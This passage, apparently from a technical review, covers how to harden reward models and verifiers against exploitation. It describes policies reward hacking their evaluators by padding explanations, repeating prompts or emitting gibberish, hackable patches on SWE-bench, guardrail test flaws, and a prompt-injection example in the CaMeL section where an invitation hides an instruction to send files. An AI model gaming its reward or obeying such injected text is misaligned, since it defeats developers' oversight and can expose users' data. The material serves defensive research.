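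The second entry shows why the leaderboard accepts adaptive attacks. Its developers added an extra operation to the best network, and AutoAttack measured 75.28%, an apparent gain of more than 1.5 points. An attack using backward pass differentiable approximation reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

These figures apply to one threat model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after changes were allowed to exceed that limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that such training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in it. Deployed systems are also far from robust. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered images by running ordinary projected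 gradient descent on public models. In hundreds of attempts to make six commercial systems misidentify people or miss prohibited content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

### Training a reward model on its own exploits

The counterpart for evaluators is to train a policy to exploit a reward model, then retrain the reward model on the exploits it finds. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called Adv-RM.

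Someone has to decide which high-scoring outputs are bad, and asking people during the search would be slow. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead. If $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second, the attacking policy's reward for an answer is

$$\begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 \text{ is above the average for ordinary answers}\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

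The constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. Suppose one answer scores 5 on the target and 1 on the second model, while another scores 1 and −3. The difference is 4 for both, but only the second answer gets a bad score from either model. With $\lambda = 10$, the rewards are −5 and 31, so the attacker learns to produce the second kind. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two scores equally, the attack's success rate in a simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%.

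The attacks targeted three leading reward models, and an attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above one that human judges preferred. The comparison was an ordinary policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Reward model | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Trained attacker | An exploit it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
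| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 24% | 83% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron, 340B | 18% | 79% | No punctuation |

Adv-RM repairs a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an exploit marked as worse. A new reward model is then trained from scratch and attacked, and the process is repeated. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward-model training. Peak quality in the simulated setting rose only a little, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. Two rounds of Adv-RM took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

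The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, a fixed, public set of comparisons, where the hardened model scored 83.99% and the ordinary one 83.29%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a larger mismatch. Its most heavily hardened reward model had a worse loss on held-out data than the original, yet a language-model judge preferred the policies trained with the hardened model.

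Bukharin and colleagues say in describing their method that the attack no longer worked after two rounds, but in their results they claim only that the models became "increasingly robust". They tested this by repeating their own attack, with a language model judging the results. Withstanding a new attack by someone else would be stronger evidence. In Go, programs that had learned to beat one adversary kept losing to new ones.

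Adv-RM's attacker also can't detect an exploit that both reward models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that its examples lack variety, because adding many more than 1,000 made the final policies worse. The attacker writes natural language, whereas Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish by searching outside natural language. They tested their attack on public Skywork reward models, so their results don't show whether Adv-RM would help against it.

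Some evidence suggests that hardening can generalize. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a second network to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal values. A detector trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits on others. But exploitation also transferred across tasks, and a policy trained to cheat on programming tasks became more sycophantic.

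### Refitting the reward during training

Adv-RM retrains the reward model between attacks. PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), comes closer to Mądry and colleagues' procedure by updating the reward while the policy learns. It reduces each answer to eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability $D$ that an answer is an expert demonstration rather than the policy's, and the policy's reward is $\log D$. As the policy changes, PARED refits the classifier on recent answers.

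They compared this with a classifier that they fitted once and then froze. The frozen classifier gave longer answers higher scores, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. The demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. With refitting, the policy's average answer stayed near 648 tokens.

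| Win rate against the original model | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With length among the features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The second row suggests that refitting mostly corrected a single shortcut, since deleting one feature worked nearly as well. Knowing which feature to delete is feasible with eight named features, but not with a reward model that has billions of weights. The advantage also varied. With a Gemma model, training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings gave a higher win rate (75.9%) than PARED did (61.8%). One language model judged all these comparisons, and its biases about style or length may have affected the results. Wiliński and colleagues say the usual risk of overoptimization remains.

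In adversarial training for image classifiers, the correct label for every attack is already known, because a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Neither Adv-RM nor PARED has an equivalent way to get the true value of a new answer from a policy. Adv-RM relies on a second reward model, which may be wrong. PARED treats every answer from the policy as a negative example, including any that are as good as the demonstrations, and its signal weakens as the policy gets closer to the demonstrations.

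### Randomized smoothing

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to obtain one for any classifier $f$, however large. They build a new classifier $g$ that adds random noise to an image many times, asks $f$ for a label each time, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

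The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. If $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the next with probability $p_B$, then $g$ returns the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$.

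The proof works because moving the image only moves the center of the noise. The noisy versions of two nearby images overlap heavily, which limits how much the probability of any label can change. In the two-label case, after a move of length $d$, the probability of the original label is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the probability from 90% to about 75% at worst, and the bound reaches 50% at a distance of 0.64. The argument requires no assumptions about $f$ or the attacker's methods. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

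On ImageNet, choosing the best of the noise levels they tried for each distance gave these results:

| Distance | Correct and certified | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

At a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 color image by that amount (0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale) gives a distance of about 12, far larger than any in the table.

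The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. It doesn't cover a rotation or any other change that moves the image farther than $R$, and it applies to $g$, not to the original network $f$. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling and accept a small chance of error. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the practical maximum at around $4\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to recognize.

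Attacks put an upper limit on robust accuracy, and proofs put a lower limit on it. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, developers have proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the best attack leaves 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network is only 44.73% accurate on unaltered images.

### Why a policy's outputs have no certified radius

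Certifying an evaluator in this way would require an agreed set of small changes that should not affect its score. Images have such a set, because changing each pixel by 0.031 rarely changes what the picture shows. But changing one character of text can make a correct answer wrong, as when "$x = 5$" becomes "$x = -5$", and a verifier certified to give both the same verdict would misjudge one of them.

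A policy also doesn't have to stay near any particular answer. The lone symbols and stock phrases that fooled verifiers in earlier experiments were not slightly altered versions of good solutions. A developer could, for example, certify that a score stays the same when words are replaced with synonyms. That might be useful, but it wouldn't cover cases where training changes the whole answer.

Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the problem by certifying against changes to the reward model's weights. For each response, they calculate a radius, which is how far the weights would have to move before training discouraged a response it now encourages, or the reverse. Their method gives responses with a small radius less influence on the policy. In most of their tests, the resulting policies won more comparisons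 than those from other methods. However, a response can have a large radius even when the reward model's judgment of it is wrong.

### Exact checkers

An evaluator doesn't need a radius if it checks a property exactly. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs and the rules are sound, a policy cannot find an accepted proof of a false statement, however strange the proofs it tries.

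The checker can't detect whether the statement matches what its author intended. Suppose a developer rewards programs that come with a proof that their output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The developer can close the gap by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but tests on ordinary sorting programs would not have revealed it.

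Mathematical statements can have errors that are harder to see. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3$ equals 0. Someone who translates a problem into Lean without allowing for this may write a statement much easier to prove than the original, or one that is false when the original is true. A policy rewarded for accepted proofs will learn to prove the easy version. If the policy also writes the statements, it can earn the same reward by choosing trivial ones.

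Exact checking therefore removes the worry that an unusual output will confuse the checker, but someone still has to judge whether the specification captures the task. That is often a much smaller job, since a person can read one statement more easily than a million proofs. Exact checking works only where people can write the goal down precisely. No one has an exact specification of good medical advice, and a checkable substitute, such as the presence of certain warnings, would bring back the problem with rubrics.

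### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The third approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this approach against prompt injection. One language model, which never sees the untrusted material, writes a short program to carry out the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each action.

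In the earlier example, an invitation contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. If the user wants the event added to a calendar, the program asks the second model for the date and then creates the event. The instruction may completely fool the second model, but no line of the program sends files, and the second model can't add one. The protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks, so a better injection doesn't help the attacker send the files.

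The injection can still make the second model return the wrong date, because its task is to report a date. If the program sends an email to an address taken from the invitation, the attacker may be able to choose that address unless a security rule prevents it. The design's security depends on these rules, and strict ones can block legitimate tasks or require the user to approve many actions.

The KL penalty is one attempt to limit a fooled evaluator in the same way. Adv-RM and PARED both use it when training their final policies, but a high enough score can outweigh it. PARED also restricts its classifier to eight features, but two of them are ratings from a language model, which a policy might learn to fool.

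Best-of-$n$ sampling sets a firmer limit. If the original model produces an exploit with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among $n$ answers is at most $np$. The evaluator can't select an exploit that isn't among those answers, however much it would overrate it. With $n = 16$ and $p = 0.01\%$, the exploit can make up at most 0.16% of the selected answers. Full training with a weak penalty could make the model produce the same exploit almost every time.

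This protection also limits the benefits. When Wiliński and colleagues used their learned reward only to choose the best of 16 answers, the chosen answer beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. They suspect the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much. Repeating the process weakens the protection. If a developer trains a new model to imitate the selected answers and then selects from that model's answers, the maximum share of exploits can grow 16-fold each round. It would be about 2.6% after two rounds and 41% after three, and after four there would be no limit.

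CaMeL can separate reading an invitation from sending files, because the user needs only the first. Training has no such separation, since an evaluator both improves and damages a policy by making some outputs more likely. A rule that blocks only the damage would have to recognize bad outputs that the evaluator scores highly, and a developer who had such a rule could use it to correct the evaluator.

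## What can fixed tests of an evaluator show, and what should be added to them?

A fixed test can predict how training against an evaluator will turn out if it includes the kinds of output that training will produce. The best evidence comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which audited several verifiers and trained a model against each one. Its task was narrow enough for a program to compute the true reward of every answer.

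### An audit of verifiers

In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks each action that an AI agent requests, such as sending an email. The decision depends on ten features of the request, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. A program then lists the features that the explanation cites.

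The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. It can therefore find every smallest set of features that settles the decision, meaning that the decision would be the same whatever values the other features had. The true reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set, with recall $R$, the largest share of any one set that the explanation cites:

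$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Explanations also lose reward for being too long or stating the wrong decision. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 but its precision was 3/8, so its true reward was 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven degraded verifiers, each with one realistic fault. The sufficiency verifier, for example, checks only how far the cited features determine the decision. It does not penalize irrelevant citations, so it gave the explanation above a perfect score.

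The audit runs each verifier on artificial explanations with known citations. Selection error is the probability that, of two explanations with different true rewards, the verifier gives the worse one the higher score. A tie counts as half an error, so guessing gives 0.5. The audit also records whether the verifier's scores are too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Suppose the sufficiency verifier scores four explanations like this:

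| Explanation | True reward | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the three features that matter | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Cites those three and five others | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Cites two of the three | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Cites only irrelevant features | 0.00 | 0.4 |

The verifier ranks four of the six possible pairs of explanations correctly. It ties the top two, which counts as half an error, and wrongly puts the second above the third, which counts as a full error, so its selection error is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Its scores are also 0.19 too high on average. In the real audit, the selection error was 0.209 and the scores averaged 0.185 too high.

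Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps while recording the true reward, which started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final rewards, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average error in score | Final true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
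| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Learning almost stopped |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Got worse without padding |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | Improved |
| Merges similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | Improved |
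| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | Improved |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on test requests ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features.

The audit distinguishes most of these outcomes. Verifiers with low selection error did little or no harm. Among those with higher error, the optimistic ones led to padding, and the pessimistic one made the model worse in a less organized way. The verifier that checks only the stated decision did not lead to padding, although the audit would suggest it could. In a short pilot run, it gave nearly every explanation the same perfect score, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences to learn from and changed nothing.

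The language-model judge shows why ranking explanations correctly matters more than scoring them at the right level. At the start of training, it gave explanations an average score of 0.884, against a true reward of 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. But the audit had found few ranking errors, and the model improved about as much as it did with the exact reward. In the audit, the same judge had scored slightly too low, so whether it scored too high or too low depended on which explanations it was given.

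They ran the audit behind these figures after the first training runs, so it explains those results but did not predict them. Replications in different software tested whether it could also predict results. For the verifier that measures recall without precision, they predicted beforehand that the model would pad its explanations and lose at least 0.05 of true reward compared with exact training. The model padded its explanations and lost 0.122.

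The size of the damage was much less predictable. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten replication runs, and clearly in seven. The drops were only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Changes to the model's trainable parts, the numerical precision and the amount of training did not explain the difference. The evidence also covers only one narrow task and models of at most about 4 billion parameters.

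### Probes for unknown exploits

The audit used six types of artificial explanations, including one that cited every feature, an extreme form of the padding that the model later learned. Without padded explanations, the audit could have made the sufficiency verifier look safe. In the four-row example, if the second row were missing, the verifier would rank the other three explanations perfectly and have zero selection error.

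Padding was easy to anticipate because the verifier's formula doesn't penalize extra citations. Developers can look for such omissions in any scoring rule they can read, but nobody can read a reward model's weights this way. Developers can also add known exploits, such as blank answers and stock openings, to a fixed test, although this mostly helps against those exploits and close variants.

Software can generate some of the probes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing, or trying large numbers of odd inputs, to verifiers for math answers, structured tool calls and simple programs. The verifiers' faults included accepting the first number in a response and treating printed text as proof that a program works. The experiments were small, and Ray identified errors by comparing each faulty verifier with a strict one. A developer who has a strict verifier can often train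 with that instead.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used programs written by the model that was about to be trained as probes. This is the programming study that Gupta and Joshi contrast with exploitable judges. The exercises came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, or about 105 each in an extended version. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The counts predicted which exercises would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

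They did not predict harm to the model's general ability. After 400 steps, models trained with the extended tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on new exercises than models trained with the original tests. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, and training didn't make those programs more common, so the early sample stayed representative. A sample like this would miss an exploit that becomes common only through training. Zhang's models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

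A stronger probe uses a language model as the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on some input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Other papers cite 28.5% from an earlier version of the audit. The tests were the same for both attackers, so a hackability rate means little unless the attacker is specified.

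Different behavior isn't always wrong. With Sonnet 5.5, the bug report described the input that exposed the difference in only 21.8% of tasks. An attack also measures what the tests would accept, not what an ordinary policy will submit. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests in a coding agent's training data, and a language-model review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes.

### An adaptive test, step by step

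Some uses of an evaluator need more than a fixed test. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that average accuracy is enough when a score is used to select among existing outputs, because the errors average out, but that a score used as a training reward must have no errors that a search can find. This understates the risk of selection, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall when they kept only the best-scoring of many answers. Still, the distinction explains why the same test result can be reassuring for one use and not for another.

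An adaptive test of a training reward would go like this:

1. Freeze the evaluator, including its prompt, its thresholds and any code that processes answers before it reads them.
2. Train policies against it with several amounts of optimization, from choosing the best of a few answers to training for longer than planned.
3. Score the outputs at each stage with a reference that played no part in the training.
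4. Repair the errors that the policies exploited.
5. Train a fresh policy against the repaired evaluator.

Some of the policies should train under the planned conditions, to show what is likely to happen. Others should get every advantage, such as no KL penalty and a description of the evaluator, for the same reason that Carlini and colleagues give attackers the design of a defense.

The test needs several budgets and random seeds because exploits take different amounts of time to appear and some problems appear in only some runs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another, training against a judge collapsed with five of ten seeds, so a single run would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

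For the third step, Wan and colleagues propose a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. The panel scores the policy before and after training, and the developer compares the two gains:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training score}}}.$$

If the training score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the panel's score rises from 0.55 to 0.61, the ratio is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, so only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio means the policy got worse while its training score rose. They also suggest recording, at each stage, the share of outputs that the training verifier passes and the panel rejects. They propose these checks for robots but report no results from using the checks.

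The panel is useful only if its members make different mistakes from the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models made such similar errors as judges that together they were worth about two independent votes. Adding more such models would not help much, so some reference scores should come from people or, where possible, exact checks.

Repairs to an evaluator also need testing. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the known exploits, 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct fix. A language-model judge reported that seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. A developer can catch such mistakes by running the repaired evaluator on known good answers as well as on the exploits.

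The last step requires a new search because a repair may block only the exploits that prompted it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, fine-tuning a judge on discovered exploits reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found short strings that fooled judges fine-tuned this way 8.75% to 31% of the time. Continuing to train the old attacker is also worthwhile, because in Go further training was enough to beat a repaired program again.

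### Giving the evaluator the right input

A test that uses a strong attack can still give a wrong result if it gives the defense information that the defense wouldn't have in use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found this problem in tests of guardrails, which are separate models that can block a request before the main model answers. The main model may also refuse the request, and evaluations usually report only the combined total. Zhang and colleagues counted the guardrail's blocks and the main model's refusals separately for one text guardrail placed in front of two models.

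| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail, per 100 | Refused by the main model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row can't occur in a deployed system, because no attacker supplies the plain request along with the disguised one. It occurs when the test program gives the guardrail the original benchmark request instead of the disguised one. Attacks then succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent. A better disguise wouldn't expose the mistake, because the guardrail never reads it. An evaluator could find the mistake by recording the exact text that the guardrail receives.

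Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a test program that stored only one version of each request. They found related weaknesses in other released code but did not find any published results that those weaknesses had inflated.

Someone testing a verifier could make a similar mistake by giving it only the extracted final answer when training will give it the whole response. The test would miss any exploit in the surrounding text, however long the policy searched. The separate counts are useful for evaluators too. If a rule-based program and a language model judge answers together, the developer should record which of them accepted each answer, because a good combined score can hide a weak component.

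### Secrecy, query limits and rotation

Developers can also try to make an evaluator harder to exploit without correcting its errors, for example by keeping its design secret so that a capable policy can't work out an exploit by reasoning about it. But feedback can replace most knowledge of the design, as in the MELON experiment, and a training run provides feedback constantly. Secrecy protects the reference panel better because the policy never receives the panel's scores. But developers who repeatedly use those scores to choose between training runs can overfit to the panel, as in the leaderboard example.

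A limit on queries gives the policy fewer chances to find an exploit. The planted biases took at least 68 steps to exploit, so a shorter run would have ended before the policy exploited them. The limit also reduces what the policy can learn from honest scores, and it does little against an exploit that the original model already produces often.

Adding noise to the scores has a similar drawback. In Arunkumar and colleagues' task, the verifier that misread 15% of features left the model worse than it started. That was heavy noise, affecting about 80% of explanations. When the verifier misread only 5% of features, the true reward still rose to 0.821.

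Rotating between evaluators can keep training from rewarding an exploit. Suppose an exploit gains 0.4 from one of four evaluators and loses 0.2 with each of the others. Its average effect is (0.4 − 0.6)/4 = −0.05, so training discourages it. But if it gains 0.4 from three of the four, the average is +0.25. Rotation therefore depends on the evaluators making different errors, and the study of nine judges gives reason to doubt that they do.

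Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments offer indirect evidence about rotating between evaluators. According to Gupta and Joshi, a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn early plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse took one on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Rotating between imperfect evaluators would probably help less.

### Cost and failed attacks

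An adaptive test repeats part of the most expensive stage of building a model, and developers have to run it again whenever the evaluator changes. The time and money this takes vary a lot. Arunkumar and colleagues' audit of a verifier requires no training, and most of their original training runs took about 75 minutes on a laptop. Rajan's attacks and checks on SWE-bench Verified cost \$14.36 in language model fees. Developers can also cover several training budgets with one run at the largest budget, by saving versions of the policy along the way and scoring each one. In the real training run, a panel adds only the work of scoring some of the outputs.

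Using a smaller or weaker policy saves the most money, but it may miss exploits. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini against the sufficiency verifier, the loss was only 0.017, well within the margin of error. After they gave the same model more preliminary training on the task, the loss was 0.087. Cheap tests are therefore more reliable for rejecting bad evaluators than for approving good ones. They should come first, with full-size tests saved for evaluators that will be used to train expensive models.

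A failed attack can be evidence that an evaluator is robust, but it isn't proof, because a better attacker might have succeeded. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the attack finds exploits that do exist. Developers can estimate this by planting known flaws in an evaluator and counting how many the attack finds.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator has an exploit within the policy's reach. If the attack finds 75% of planted flaws, as the policies did with the eight biases, and then finds nothing in the real evaluator, the chance falls to

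$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5} = 20\%.$$

If the attack finds 10% of planted flaws, the chance falls only to 47%, so the test was hardly worth running. Both figures assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Real flaws are probably harder to find, since developers can plant only flaws they have thought of. The estimate also applies only to policies and budgets like those in the test, so a developer who later trains a stronger model, or trains for ten times as long, needs a new estimate.
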